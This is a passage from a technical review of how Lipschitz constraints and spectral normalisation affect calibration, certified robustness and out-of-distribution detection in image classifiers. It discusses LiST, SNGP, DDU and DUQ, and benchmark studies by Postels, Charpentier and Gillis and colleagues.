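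An untrained network gives nearly uniform probabilities, so L rises quickly at first. As the network fits the training data, it becomes over-confident and L falls. On CIFAR-10, starting L at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 led to final bounds within 3% of one another. But LiST converges slowly, taking about 2,200 epochs to reach its stopping point, where L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. The ordinary network trained for 100 epochs.

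Chiron and colleagues also prove that a calibrated bound exists if T* is below one for small L, above one for large L, and changes continuously in between. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this continuity, and the proof doesn't show that the bound is unique.

Once L has settled, LiST fixes it and trains for another 100 epochs on all the data, including the tenth that was held out. It does this because known limits on the gap between training and test performance grow with L/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Returning the held-out data tightens such a limit by about 5%, which doesn't guarantee a better network. Accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet. ECE fell slightly on two of the datasets and rose slightly on CIFAR-100. The extra epochs could account for gains this small, since the comparison doesn't include a network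 trained for the same time without the returned data.

The final bound also depends on the size of the training set. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the bound was 34.7 and accuracy was 86.9%. These fell to 15.7 and 77.4% with 10,000 images, and to 5.2 and 52.5% with 1,000. The lower bounds are better explained by the drop in accuracy, because a less accurate network must be less confident to be calibrated. Chiron and colleagues give this explanation for the gap between 32 and 1.85, but here they attribute the lower bounds to a less complex task, although the task is the same. The calibrated bound therefore isn't a constant of the dataset, and they acknowledge that it doesn't transfer to another architecture or training procedure.

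### LiST against other training methods

The table shows each method's results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Attacked accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a set of attack algorithms, has searched for changes of length up to 0.5 that cause misclassification. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the Lipschitz bound proves that no change of length up to 0.14 can alter the prediction. Label smoothing and focal loss are training losses that discourage extreme confidence, and adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples.

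| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.047 | 0.3% | none |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 0.060 | 0.6% | none |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 0.017 | 0.1% | none |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 0.077 | 61.9% | none |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2% | 0.135 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7% | 0.016 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.008 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
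| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 0.012 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

LiST had the lowest ECE and was far more robust than the ordinary network, but it was 6.4 percentage points less accurate. Its lead in calibration is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, Chiron and colleagues give an ECE of 0.013 for LiST on CIFAR-10 at the same final bound, which is close to the results for L = 32 and focal loss.

The LiST experiments left out temperature scaling for all the baselines to compare how well each training method calibrates a network by itself. With one fitted temperature, the ordinary network would keep its 93.0% accuracy and might well match LiST's ECE. It would not become more robust, because the certified radius around an input is the margin divided by √2·L, and a temperature divides both the margin and L by the same number. LiST's advantage over temperature scaling is that it provides both calibration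 and certified robustness.

The last row of the table uses an offset, which subtracts 3 from the correct class's logit in the training loss to push the network towards larger margins. Both versions of LiST are well calibrated, although their accuracies differ by almost 10 percentage points. We can therefore use calibration to choose a bound for a given loss, but not to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

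On harder datasets, calibration held up better than accuracy. LiST reached 57.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.016 on CIFAR-100, and 42.8% with an ECE of 0.021 on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was about 21% on both, and certified accuracy was 10.4% and 12.9%, respectively. These results come from single runs, and the paper reports no figures for unconstrained networks on either dataset. As a rough comparison, the plain Wide ResNet of Mukhoti and colleagues, a larger network, reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

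Chiron and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but they name it as a possible next step. Their calibration results can't replace that test, because they come from familiar images and LiST adjusts only the upper bound.

### Can a tightly bounded classifier be accurate?

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz bound need not reduce accuracy in classification. If a classifier g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has a constant of at most 1 and predicts the same class for every input. Dividing by L wouldn't work in regression, where the size of the output matters.

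The bound limits the slope of the logits but not the shape of the boundary between classes. For two classes, the output can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however jagged the boundary is. Béthune and colleagues tested this in practice by training a three-layer network with a bound of 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and the network learned 99.9% of the labels.

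*Pay attention to your loss* attributes the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks largely to the loss. Its temperature τ multiplies the logits inside the loss, so it works like 1/T. Training with L = 1 and τ = 32 is equivalent to training with L = 32 and τ = 1, and most software uses τ = 1 by default. An appendix reports the effect of τ on small CIFAR-10 networks, all trained with L = 1 and without data augmentation.

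| τ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% |

Accuracy rose with τ, but certified accuracy peaked at τ = 2. Another small network with a bound of 1 reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen loss, so the default loss explains a good part of the low accuracy that others had reported.

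However, dividing by L shows only that an accurate function with a small Lipschitz constant exists, not that a network with a limit on every layer can represent it. A plain ReLU network can represent it if the limit applies only to spectral norms. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and adjusting the biases to match scales all the logits down by the product of the norms. But if that product is a million, the margins shrink to a millionth of their size, and a softmax with an ordinary temperature gives almost equal probabilities.

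Orthogonal layers don't allow this rescaling, because they fix the smaller singular values too. For some architectures, approximation theorems partly make up for this. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that a family of residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate, on a bounded region, every single-output function with the same limit, if width and depth can grow. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as most classifiers. The theorems also don't ensure that training will find the right weights.

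In experiments, a gap in accuracy remained even at L = 128, where Chiron and colleagues' network was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18. The upper bound may not be the only cause, since the bounded network also uses orthogonal layers and replaces batch normalisation with a version that does not rescale. According to *LipNeXt*, earlier networks with certified Lipschitz bounds often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 and did markedly worse on ImageNet.

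The drop in accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes classifiers trained with a penalty on stretching the distance between nearby inputs. Raising the weight of this penalty from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes.

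Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, offer an explanation that fits both the theory and the experiments. They found that networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can fit their training data robustly, and can generalise well when robustness is not required. But it is hard to make these networks generalise robustly, which Prach and Lampert attribute to features that are informative but very small.

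To show how this can happen, they construct a problem in which one input coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. The other coordinates are each +1 or −1, and together they also determine the label through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny coordinate and is always right. A robust classifier can't rely on it, because a tiny change to the input erases it, so it has to learn the rule from examples of nearly every combination of the other coordinates. With 20 of those, there are about a million combinations.

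Real images have a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert reduced images to directions that contain very little of the variation in the data, and ordinary classifiers were still accurate. To use such small differences, a network must stretch them a lot, which a low upper bound prevents. More training data can partly compensate. Brau and colleagues summarise Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 results as a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set.

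Béthune and colleagues are therefore right that the bound doesn't limit which class boundaries are possible. But a low bound with an ordinary loss and a limited training set will usually reduce accuracy, and the drop can be large on difficult images.

### Limits on each layer and on the whole network

LiST adjusts a single bound for the whole network but enforces it layer by layer. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, argues that layer-wise enforcement is stricter than necessary. In a network with one hidden neuron and two weights, W₁ and W₂, a limit of 1 on the product |W₁|·|W₂| allows weights of 4 and 0.25, but a limit of 1 on each weight does not. With more layers, the layer-wise limits exclude an even larger share of the weights that the product limit allows.

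In a plain ReLU network, though, the excluded weights add no new functions. For example, 0.25·ReLU(4x + b) equals ReLU(x + b/4), where both weights are 1. The same rebalancing works for larger matrices if all the biases are free. Layer-wise limits exclude functions when the activation doesn't scale this way, as with tanh, or when the limits also fix the smaller singular values. Otherwise, the limits can affect accuracy only by changing how the network trains.

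Gouk and colleagues point out that Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm regularisation adds up a penalty for each layer, while the network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' norms. If two layers have norms of 4 and 0.25, a penalty on the product pushes the smaller norm down 16 times as hard as the larger one, but Yoshida and Miyato's penalty mostly shrinks the larger one.

Couellan tested the idea by predicting Boston house prices with a ReLU network that had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. Penalising the product of the spectral norms gave a lower validation error than penalising each layer separately, at every level of input noise. But the product of the reported norms was 12.3 with the network-wide penalty, 13.5 with the layer-wise penalties and 10.0 with no penalty. Since neither penalty lowered the bound, the better predictions are weak evidence that Lipschitz control helps.

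### Checking a calibration gain against temperature scaling

An upper bound can lower confidence much as a temperature does, so a lower ECE alone does not show that a regulariser improved a network's uncertainty estimates beyond rescaling its confidence. A fair comparison would apply temperature scaling to the unregularised network, and also to the regularised one, because its calibration may still improve. Venkataramanan and Denzler do neither in their comparison of penalties.

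Comparing methods after temperature scaling can change their ranking. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found almost no correlation between the ECE rankings of many architectures trained on CIFAR-10 before and after temperature scaling. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) reports that eight training methods performed more similarly after temperature scaling. On the text dataset 20 Newsgroups, plain cross-entropy had an ECE of 0.029 after scaling, and the seven alternatives ranged from 0.027 to 0.051.

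*Meta-Calibration* also notes that temperature scaling is ineffective when the data change after training, because the held-out data no longer match the model's inputs. A regulariser that offers no advantage on clean test images could still be useful on damaged ones, so comparisons should include both.

The link between the upper bound and confidence is also weaker when a method constrains only the feature extractor. LiST constrains every layer up to the logits, but in SNGP and the Distance-informed Neural Process, the unconstrained output layer or decoder can enlarge the logits again. This may be why spectral normalisation alone hardly changed ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images in the SNGP experiments.

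## Does a stronger constraint give better uncertainty? Two benchmark studies

Two studies have tested whether a stronger distance-preserving constraint improves a model's uncertainty estimates, and neither found that it reliably does. A stronger constraint should help if preserving distances improves these estimates, at least until it reduces accuracy too much. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of the constraint and compared several methods on gradually changing images. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, removed spectral normalisation and then residual connections from two models to see what each contributes.

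### How Postels and colleagues measured calibration

Postels and colleagues compared DUQ, SNGP and DDU with three methods that counter feature collapse without limiting distances. MIR adds a decoder that reconstructs the image from its features. DCU trains the network to distinguish individual images, and PostNet learns a probability density over the features while training the classifier. The baselines were a plain softmax network, dropout and a deep ensemble.

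ECE requires probabilities, and most of these methods give only an uncertainty score. Postels and colleagues therefore measured whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones, using the AUROC for separating the two groups and the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute the rAULC, they sorted the predictions from most to least certain and took the accuracy of the first prediction, the first two, and so on. They then divided each accuracy by the overall accuracy, averaged the ratios, subtracted 1, and divided the result by its value for a perfect ordering. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one about 0.

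For example, suppose two of four predictions are correct and rank first and third in certainty. The ratios are 2, 1, 1.33 and 1, and their mean minus one is 0.33. A perfect ordering gives 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.33/0.58, or 0.57.

Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions, although Postels and colleagues call this calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time, with confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, could get a perfect score even though its ECE would be at least 0.35. A low score means the model's uncertainty does not reliably separate wrong predictions from correct ones, and temperature scaling can do little about that.

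### Corrupted images and changing weather

The first test evaluated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on clean images and on images damaged in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The accuracies below are for clean images only, while the other columns cover clean and damaged images together.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC | rAULC | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
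| Plain network | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 61.5% | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 62.8% | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 61.1% | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 60.9% | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 61.7% | 0.726 | 0.514 |
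| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 0.706 | 64.2% | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 52.0% | 0.743 | 0.603 |

SNGP beat the plain network on both datasets but did worse than dropout and the ensemble. DDU had the lowest scores. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 because its centroids became too noisy.

Postels and colleagues then tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They corrupted street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset in the same 15 ways. For a more realistic shift, they used the CARLA driving simulator to render scenes in which the sun sinks from overhead to below the horizon and the rain gets heavier.

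| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes | rAULC, Cityscapes | AUROC, CARLA | rAULC, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

They conclude that SNGP consistently beats the plain network, but on the CARLA scenes SNGP scored slightly lower than it on both measures, and no method had a clear advantage. DDU's uncertainty ranked pixels worse than a random ordering, so it was useless for finding mislabelled ones.

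The constraint can't explain the gap between SNGP and DDU, because both used spectral normalisation, with c = 7 on CIFAR-10. The gap more likely comes from the uncertainty score. Postels and colleagues used only DDU's density, not its separate score for ambiguous inputs. An ambiguous image of a familiar kind can have a high density even when the model misclassifies it.

Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by the loss on held-out data, which gave DUQ a gradient penalty of zero on CIFAR-10. Their DUQ is therefore a centroid model with nothing to prevent feature collapse, so its results don't show whether a constraint helps.

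### Varying the strength of the constraint

To study constraint strength directly, Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits with many settings. They varied the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.5 for DUQ and the bound c from 1 to 15 for SNGP and DDU. They then rotated the test digits in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180, and correlated each method's setting with its rAULC.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
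|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Only MIR clearly improved with stronger regularisation. Postels and colleagues found the same on FashionMNIST, and also when they measured OOD detection instead. They describe the correlation for distance-based methods as weak, but for DUQ it is strong, and a larger penalty made the uncertainty estimates worse.

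The signs for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret, because a smaller c means a stronger constraint and the paper doesn't specify whether the correlation accounts for this. Either way, the signs are opposite, so stronger normalisation went with better uncertainty in one method and worse uncertainty in the other, although both use the same constraint.

A constraint may help at moderate strength even if its strength correlates only weakly with the score. For example, if strengths of 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation is zero. In the ablations of DUQ's λ and DNP's bounds, scores also peaked at intermediate settings. The rotation test is also flawed, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A network that confidently reads it as a 9 makes an error that no sensible uncertainty score would predict.

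The most serious problem is the network, which had three hidden layers of 100 units. Postels and colleagues mention no residual connections in it, although they note elsewhere that spectral normalisation requires them. Without them, a smaller c tightens only the upper Lipschitz bound, and the first layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers, rules out a lower bound anyway. The SNGP and DDU results therefore show the effect of varying the upper bound, not of preserving distances more strictly. This objection applies only partly to the DUQ result, since a gradient penalty doesn't depend on the architecture.

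### Is Euclidean distance to blame?

Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraint fails because it preserves Euclidean distance, which they consider meaningless for high-dimensional data such as images. They don't test this hypothesis.

A simple calculation supports it for photographs. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing an 8 by 8 patch, perhaps the one that shows an animal's head, by 0.3 per value moves it only 4.2. A network that preserved these distances would react more to the lighting than to the altered head. Residual networks make this worse because, according to the frequency analysis by Smith and colleagues, they preserve low frequencies best, and a uniform change in brightness has the lowest frequency of all.

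But the hypothesis is a poor fit for the experiment it is meant to explain. Euclidean distance works well on MNIST, where copying the label of the nearest training image gives about 97% accuracy, compared with about 35% on CIFAR-10. If a poor distance measure were the main obstacle, stronger constraints should have helped on MNIST. MIR's results are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because its usual reconstruction loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the image and its copy, yet it was the only method that improved steadily. The missing residual connections are a simpler explanation for the SNGP and DDU results. Settling the question for photographs would require training the same residual network to preserve a different distance, such as one based on image content.

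### Residual connections or the bound?

Charpentier and colleagues studied DUE, which has a Gaussian process as its output layer, and the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), which uses a density. NatPN fits a normalising flow to the features and converts the density at an input's features into a number n of imaginary observations. Its prediction is

(n₀·u + n·p) / (n₀ + n),

where p contains the softmax probabilities, u is a uniform distribution over the classes, and n₀ is the weight of that default. With ten classes, n₀ = 10 and a softmax probability of 0.9, the prediction is 0.82 if n = 90 and only 0.17 if n = 1. Far from the training data the density approaches zero, and every class gets the same probability.

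They trained both models in three configurations: a ResNet without its residual connections, an ordinary ResNet, and a ResNet with spectral normalisation on its convolutions, dense layers and batch normalisation. They measured accuracy, OOD detection and the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label (lower is better). Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can improve even if calibration doesn't.

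A toy problem shows most clearly what each component does. Two clusters of points lie at the same height, so the classifier can ignore the vertical coordinate. Residual connections alone kept that coordinate in the features. With a large c, the normalised network behaved just like the one with only residual connections. Charpentier and colleagues therefore credit residual connections with most of the protection against feature collapse.

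On images, where they report the comparison in plots, adding the bound had mixed effects:

- **OOD detection:** It could improve on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. There was no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, and the gains varied from one OOD dataset to another.
- **Accuracy and Brier score on shifted data:** Both could get worse. The shifted data were coloured MNIST digits, mildly damaged CIFAR images and Camelyon's own shifted test set.

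The coloured digits show how the same constraint can help detection but harm generalisation. Charpentier and colleagues made them by copying a grey digit into three colour channels and setting one channel to zero. This moves the image by 58% of its Euclidean norm. A distance-aware network should therefore treat the digit as unfamiliar, even though a useful classifier should still recognise it.

In the original evidence for DUE, OOD detection got much worse with VGG-19. This study's toy problem suggests that the missing residual connections caused a good part of that drop.

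However, the study tests only a loose bound. Charpentier and colleagues chose c = 4 for DUE and c = 5 for NatPN based on results on held-out data, but the proof of a lower bound requires c below one. Their third configuration is therefore an ordinary ResNet with a loose upper limit on stretching. They also didn't test a bound without residual connections, the case for which Venkataramanan and Denzler designed their bi-Lipschitz penalty.

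### Reconstruction as an alternative

Adding a reconstruction term to the training loss is another way to stop features from collapsing. A decoder is trained to rebuild the input from the features, and the term is its squared error. If two images at distance d have the same features, the decoder produces the same output for both, and the two squared errors add up to at least d²/2. If the errors add up to less than this, the two images must have different features.

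This argument applies only to the images the decoder trains on. Dropping a direction also adds little reconstruction error if the training data hardly vary along it. If their standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, dropping it adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, but a new input that differs greatly in that direction can then no longer be detected from that difference. In the toy problem of Charpentier and colleagues, features trained with a reconstruction term did collapse from two dimensions to one.

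On MNIST, a larger reconstruction weight improved both performance on coloured digits and NatPN's OOD detection, which is consistent with the strong correlation that Postels and colleagues found for MIR. It improved neither on CIFAR, where the reconstructed images lost much of their detail. MIR and DDU both fit Gaussians to the features. MIR was better at detecting SVHN in the earlier study, with an AUROC of 0.916 against 0.663, but DDU did unusually badly in that study.

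### What defenders can reply

The DDU result is the easiest to dispute. Mukhoti and colleagues, and later Hofman and colleagues, found that DDU detects far-OOD images well on CIFAR-10. Postels and colleagues used weaker networks, with a plain accuracy of 88% instead of 96%, and limited the features to 100 dimensions, so their DDU scores probably understate what the method can do.

They also write that Liu and colleagues had measured SNGP's calibration only on in-distribution data, but the SNGP paper also reports ECE on corrupted images. SNGP improves on a plain network under such corruption in both the original and the new results. It nearly matched ensembles in the original paper but clearly trailed them on CIFAR-10 in the new results.

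The choice of c is open to a similar objection. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest workable c, but selection by held-out loss doesn't specifically favour it. Neither study tested a residual network with c below one, where the theory applies. Defenders can't rely on this too heavily, though, because the original image experiments with SNGP and DUE didn't test one either.

The output layer may matter more than either study's main result suggests. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced NatPN's simple normalising flow with a more flexible one, its average OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.510 to 0.729, while accuracy barely changed. Pretraining also had a large effect. Starting a DUE model from ImageNet weights instead of CIFAR-100 weights raised its average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.902 and its accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. A whole system's result, good or bad, therefore doesn't prove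 whether its constraint works.

The last reply is that small datasets exaggerate the problem. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and all of them except DUQ on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty estimates predicted errors less well as the images became more corrupted, but on ImageNet they stayed almost as good, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The two datasets' rankings of methods for OOD detection had a correlation of only 0.37. CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence about larger systems. But nearly all the methods did better on ImageNet, including the plain network, so the improvement gives no particular support to distance preservation.

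### Later benchmarks

DDU's weakness on subtle shifts also appears at larger scale. Mucsányi and colleagues tuned each method separately, then tested how well it could distinguish clean ImageNet photographs from mildly damaged ones. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Hofman and colleagues also found it weak on near-OOD images in their ImageNet experiments.

SNGP's advantage over a plain network, by contrast, disappeared in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Mucsányi and colleagues also trained SNGP's output layer without spectral normalisation. When they used a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, the average model uncertainty on test images was 0.016 with normalisation and 0.015 without it; both were close to zero when they used all the data. Normalisation therefore hardly affected uncertainty on familiar images, but the comparison did not include unfamiliar ones.

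*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small network with a fixed design, where adding normalisation and a residual connection together raised an ensemble's far-OOD score from 0.544 to 0.628.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) found that ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration under shift better than models built from stacked Gaussian processes, some of which were well calibrated on unshifted data. This suggests that a Gaussian process does not by itself make uncertainty robust, although SNGP and DUE use one differently, as a single output layer on a neural network. In a 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still cite Postels and colleagues' warning that deterministic methods are sensitive to architecture and training.

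The least favourable recent results come from *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026). Mulder and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise real or imagined movements from electrical recordings of brain signals, left one kind of movement out of training, and tested whether uncertainty was higher on it. Across three datasets, the median AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 for DDU and 0.47 to 0.51 for DUQ, no better than chance, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for dropout and 0.55 to 0.67 for a plain softmax. This is a weak test of the constraint, because they applied spectral normalisation to only one layer and trained DUQ's output layer on a frozen feature extractor, where a gradient penalty could not have changed the features.

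## Distance preservation or feature quality: three tests of the explanation

The usual explanation for why Lipschitz constraints improve uncertainty estimates is that they make features preserve the distances between inputs. If this is right, a constraint must improve distance preservation, and that must in turn improve the estimates. Most experiments have checked only whether the estimates improved. But a constraint may also improve them by making the features better in general, in which case accuracy should rise too.

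Three groups have tested the explanation more directly. One added the constraint in steps to a fixed architecture, and another measured how well the features preserve distances. The third found that detection improves as a network moves images of the same class closer together, which is hard to reconcile with preserving the distances between them.

### Two detectors on frozen features

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues train a classifier, freeze its feature extractor and fit detectors to the features. The detectors can't change the features, so the detection results depend on what the features already contain.

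One detector is a last-layer ensemble, which puts 32 linear output layers, called heads, on the same features. The heads start from different random weights and learn the same classes. The uncertainty score measures their disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and two heads give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, and the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both heads give 0.5, the score is 0 because their predictions are the same, even though both are uncertain.

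The other detector uses orthonormal certificates and needs no labels. Each certificate is a linear function of the features, trained to be close to zero on the training data. The weight vectors must be perpendicular to one another and have length one, since otherwise they could all shrink to zero or converge to the same direction. The score is the length of the vector of certificate values. It is large when an input's features have large components in directions where the training features have almost none.

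For the main ablation, Gillis and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used the other five classes as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data. The table gives AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Ensemble, near-OOD | Ensemble, far-OOD | Certificates, near-OOD | Certificates, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.2% | 0.637 | 0.676 | 0.456 | 0.305 |
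| Spectral normalisation | 81.1% | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.473 | 0.315 |
| Spectral normalisation and residual connection | 84.0% | 0.659 | 0.737 | 0.505 | 0.202 |

Spectral normalisation alone did not help the ensemble. When a residual connection was added, far-OOD detection rose from 0.676 to 0.737. This fits the theory and the finding of Charpentier and colleagues that residual connections do most to prevent feature collapse. But Gillis and colleagues did not test a residual connection without normalisation, so their ablation can't show whether normalisation contributed. Accuracy also rose by 3.8 percentage points, so the features may have become better. Gillis and colleagues report no distance measurements that would distinguish these explanations.

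The certificates stayed far below chance on SVHN, which means that house numbers tended to score as more typical than the CIFAR-10 test images. The full constraint made this worse. Gillis and colleagues conclude that feature quality, not smoothness, determines how well the certificates work. Their main evidence is a comparison with WRN-10-4, a Wide ResNet with an accuracy of 93.5%. On its features, the certificates' far-OOD AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.223 for the small network in the same set of runs. However, the Wide ResNet also has residual connections, so the two networks differ in more than feature quality.

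The certificates fail partly because their score depends on the length of a feature vector as well as its direction. Suppose the training data lie along the first axis and a single certificate measures the second coordinate. A familiar input with features (10, 0.5) scores 0.5, while an unfamiliar one with features (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.3. Dividing by the length of the feature vector gives 0.05 and 0.71, so the unfamiliar input now scores higher, as it should. This change raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18 on all four networks tested. On SVHN, it raised the small network's AUROC from 0.218 to 0.511 but lowered WRN-10-4's from 0.794 to 0.300. A ResNet-18's average AUROC over three far-OOD datasets rose from 0.677 to 0.872. Because the choice of score changes the results this much on identical features, the certificates' failure in the ablation is weak evidence against distance preservation.

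### What orthonormal heads add

The ensemble in the ablation had orthonormal heads. A penalty on the squared cosine between the heads' weight vectors pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular, whereas orthogonal regularisation acts on the singular values of each layer. The next table compares ordinary heads with orthonormal ones. Weight diversity is one minus the average absolute cosine between the heads' weight vectors, so it is 0 for parallel vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones.

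| Network | Weight diversity | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.037 → 0.981 | 0.646 → 0.656 | 0.697 → 0.685 |
| WRN-10-4 | 0.038 → 0.970 | 0.746 → 0.771 | 0.845 → 0.869 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.273 → 0.991 | 0.812 → 0.843 | 0.858 → 0.892 |

The penalty made the weights almost perpendicular in every network, but it clearly improved detection only in the two stronger ones. Perpendicular weights also don't ensure different predictions. On the small network, the variance between the predictions of ten orthonormal heads was 0.00005, compared with 0.022 for ten separately trained networks. The heads had an ECE of 0.135, compared with 0.119 for a single network and 0.035 for the ten separate networks.

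Gillis and colleagues therefore propose penalising the correlation between the heads' activations. On the small network, this raised the variance between heads to 0.009 and lowered ECE to 0.090, but far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.679 to 0.605. On the ResNet-18, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.892 to 0.912. More disagreement between heads thus helped detection only on the network whose features were already good.

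The best detector on the ResNet-18 was simpler than any of these. It measures the distance from an input's features to their 50th nearest neighbour in the training data, and reached 0.887 on near-OOD and 0.934 on far-OOD images. This was an ordinary network without spectral normalisation, so distances between features can be informative without a Lipschitz constraint.

### Adversarial training as a form of smoothing

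Adversarial training also makes a network smoother. For each training image, an attack searches for the small change that most increases the loss, and the network then trains on the changed image. The network learns to give nearly the same prediction in a small region around each image, which lowers its slope there. Gillis and colleagues used this to vary smoothness while keeping the architecture fixed. They compared a normally trained WRN-28-10, a larger Wide ResNet, with three adversarially trained ones. The last three columns give AUROC on SVHN.

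| Network | Accuracy | Certificates | Orthonormal heads | Heads with activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Robust, Carmon | 89.7% | 0.622 | 0.872 | 0.908 |
| Robust, Gowal | 89.4% | 0.509 | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| Robust, Rebuffi | 87.4% | 0.577 | 0.836 | 0.893 |

All three robust networks were worse than the ordinary network at detecting SVHN, whichever detector was used. They were also worse on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, except that two of them matched the ordinary network with the activation penalty. If smoothness were enough for good detection, they should have done better.

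Gillis and colleagues concede that the comparison confounds smoothness with accuracy, because adversarial training lowers accuracy and changes the geometry of the features. They attribute the weaker detection to poorer features because weaker detection accompanies lower accuracy. This explanation is plausible for the ensembles, where the least accurate network also had the lowest scores, but it fits the certificates less well, since the network with 89.4% accuracy did worse than the one with 87.4%.

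The test also covers only the upper bound in the distance-preservation claim. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, which favours a low upper Lipschitz bound, but it does nothing to maintain a lower bound and may lead the network to discard information. The result is therefore evidence that smoothness alone doesn't improve detection, but advocates of a two-sided constraint never claimed that it did.

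### A test with known uncertainty

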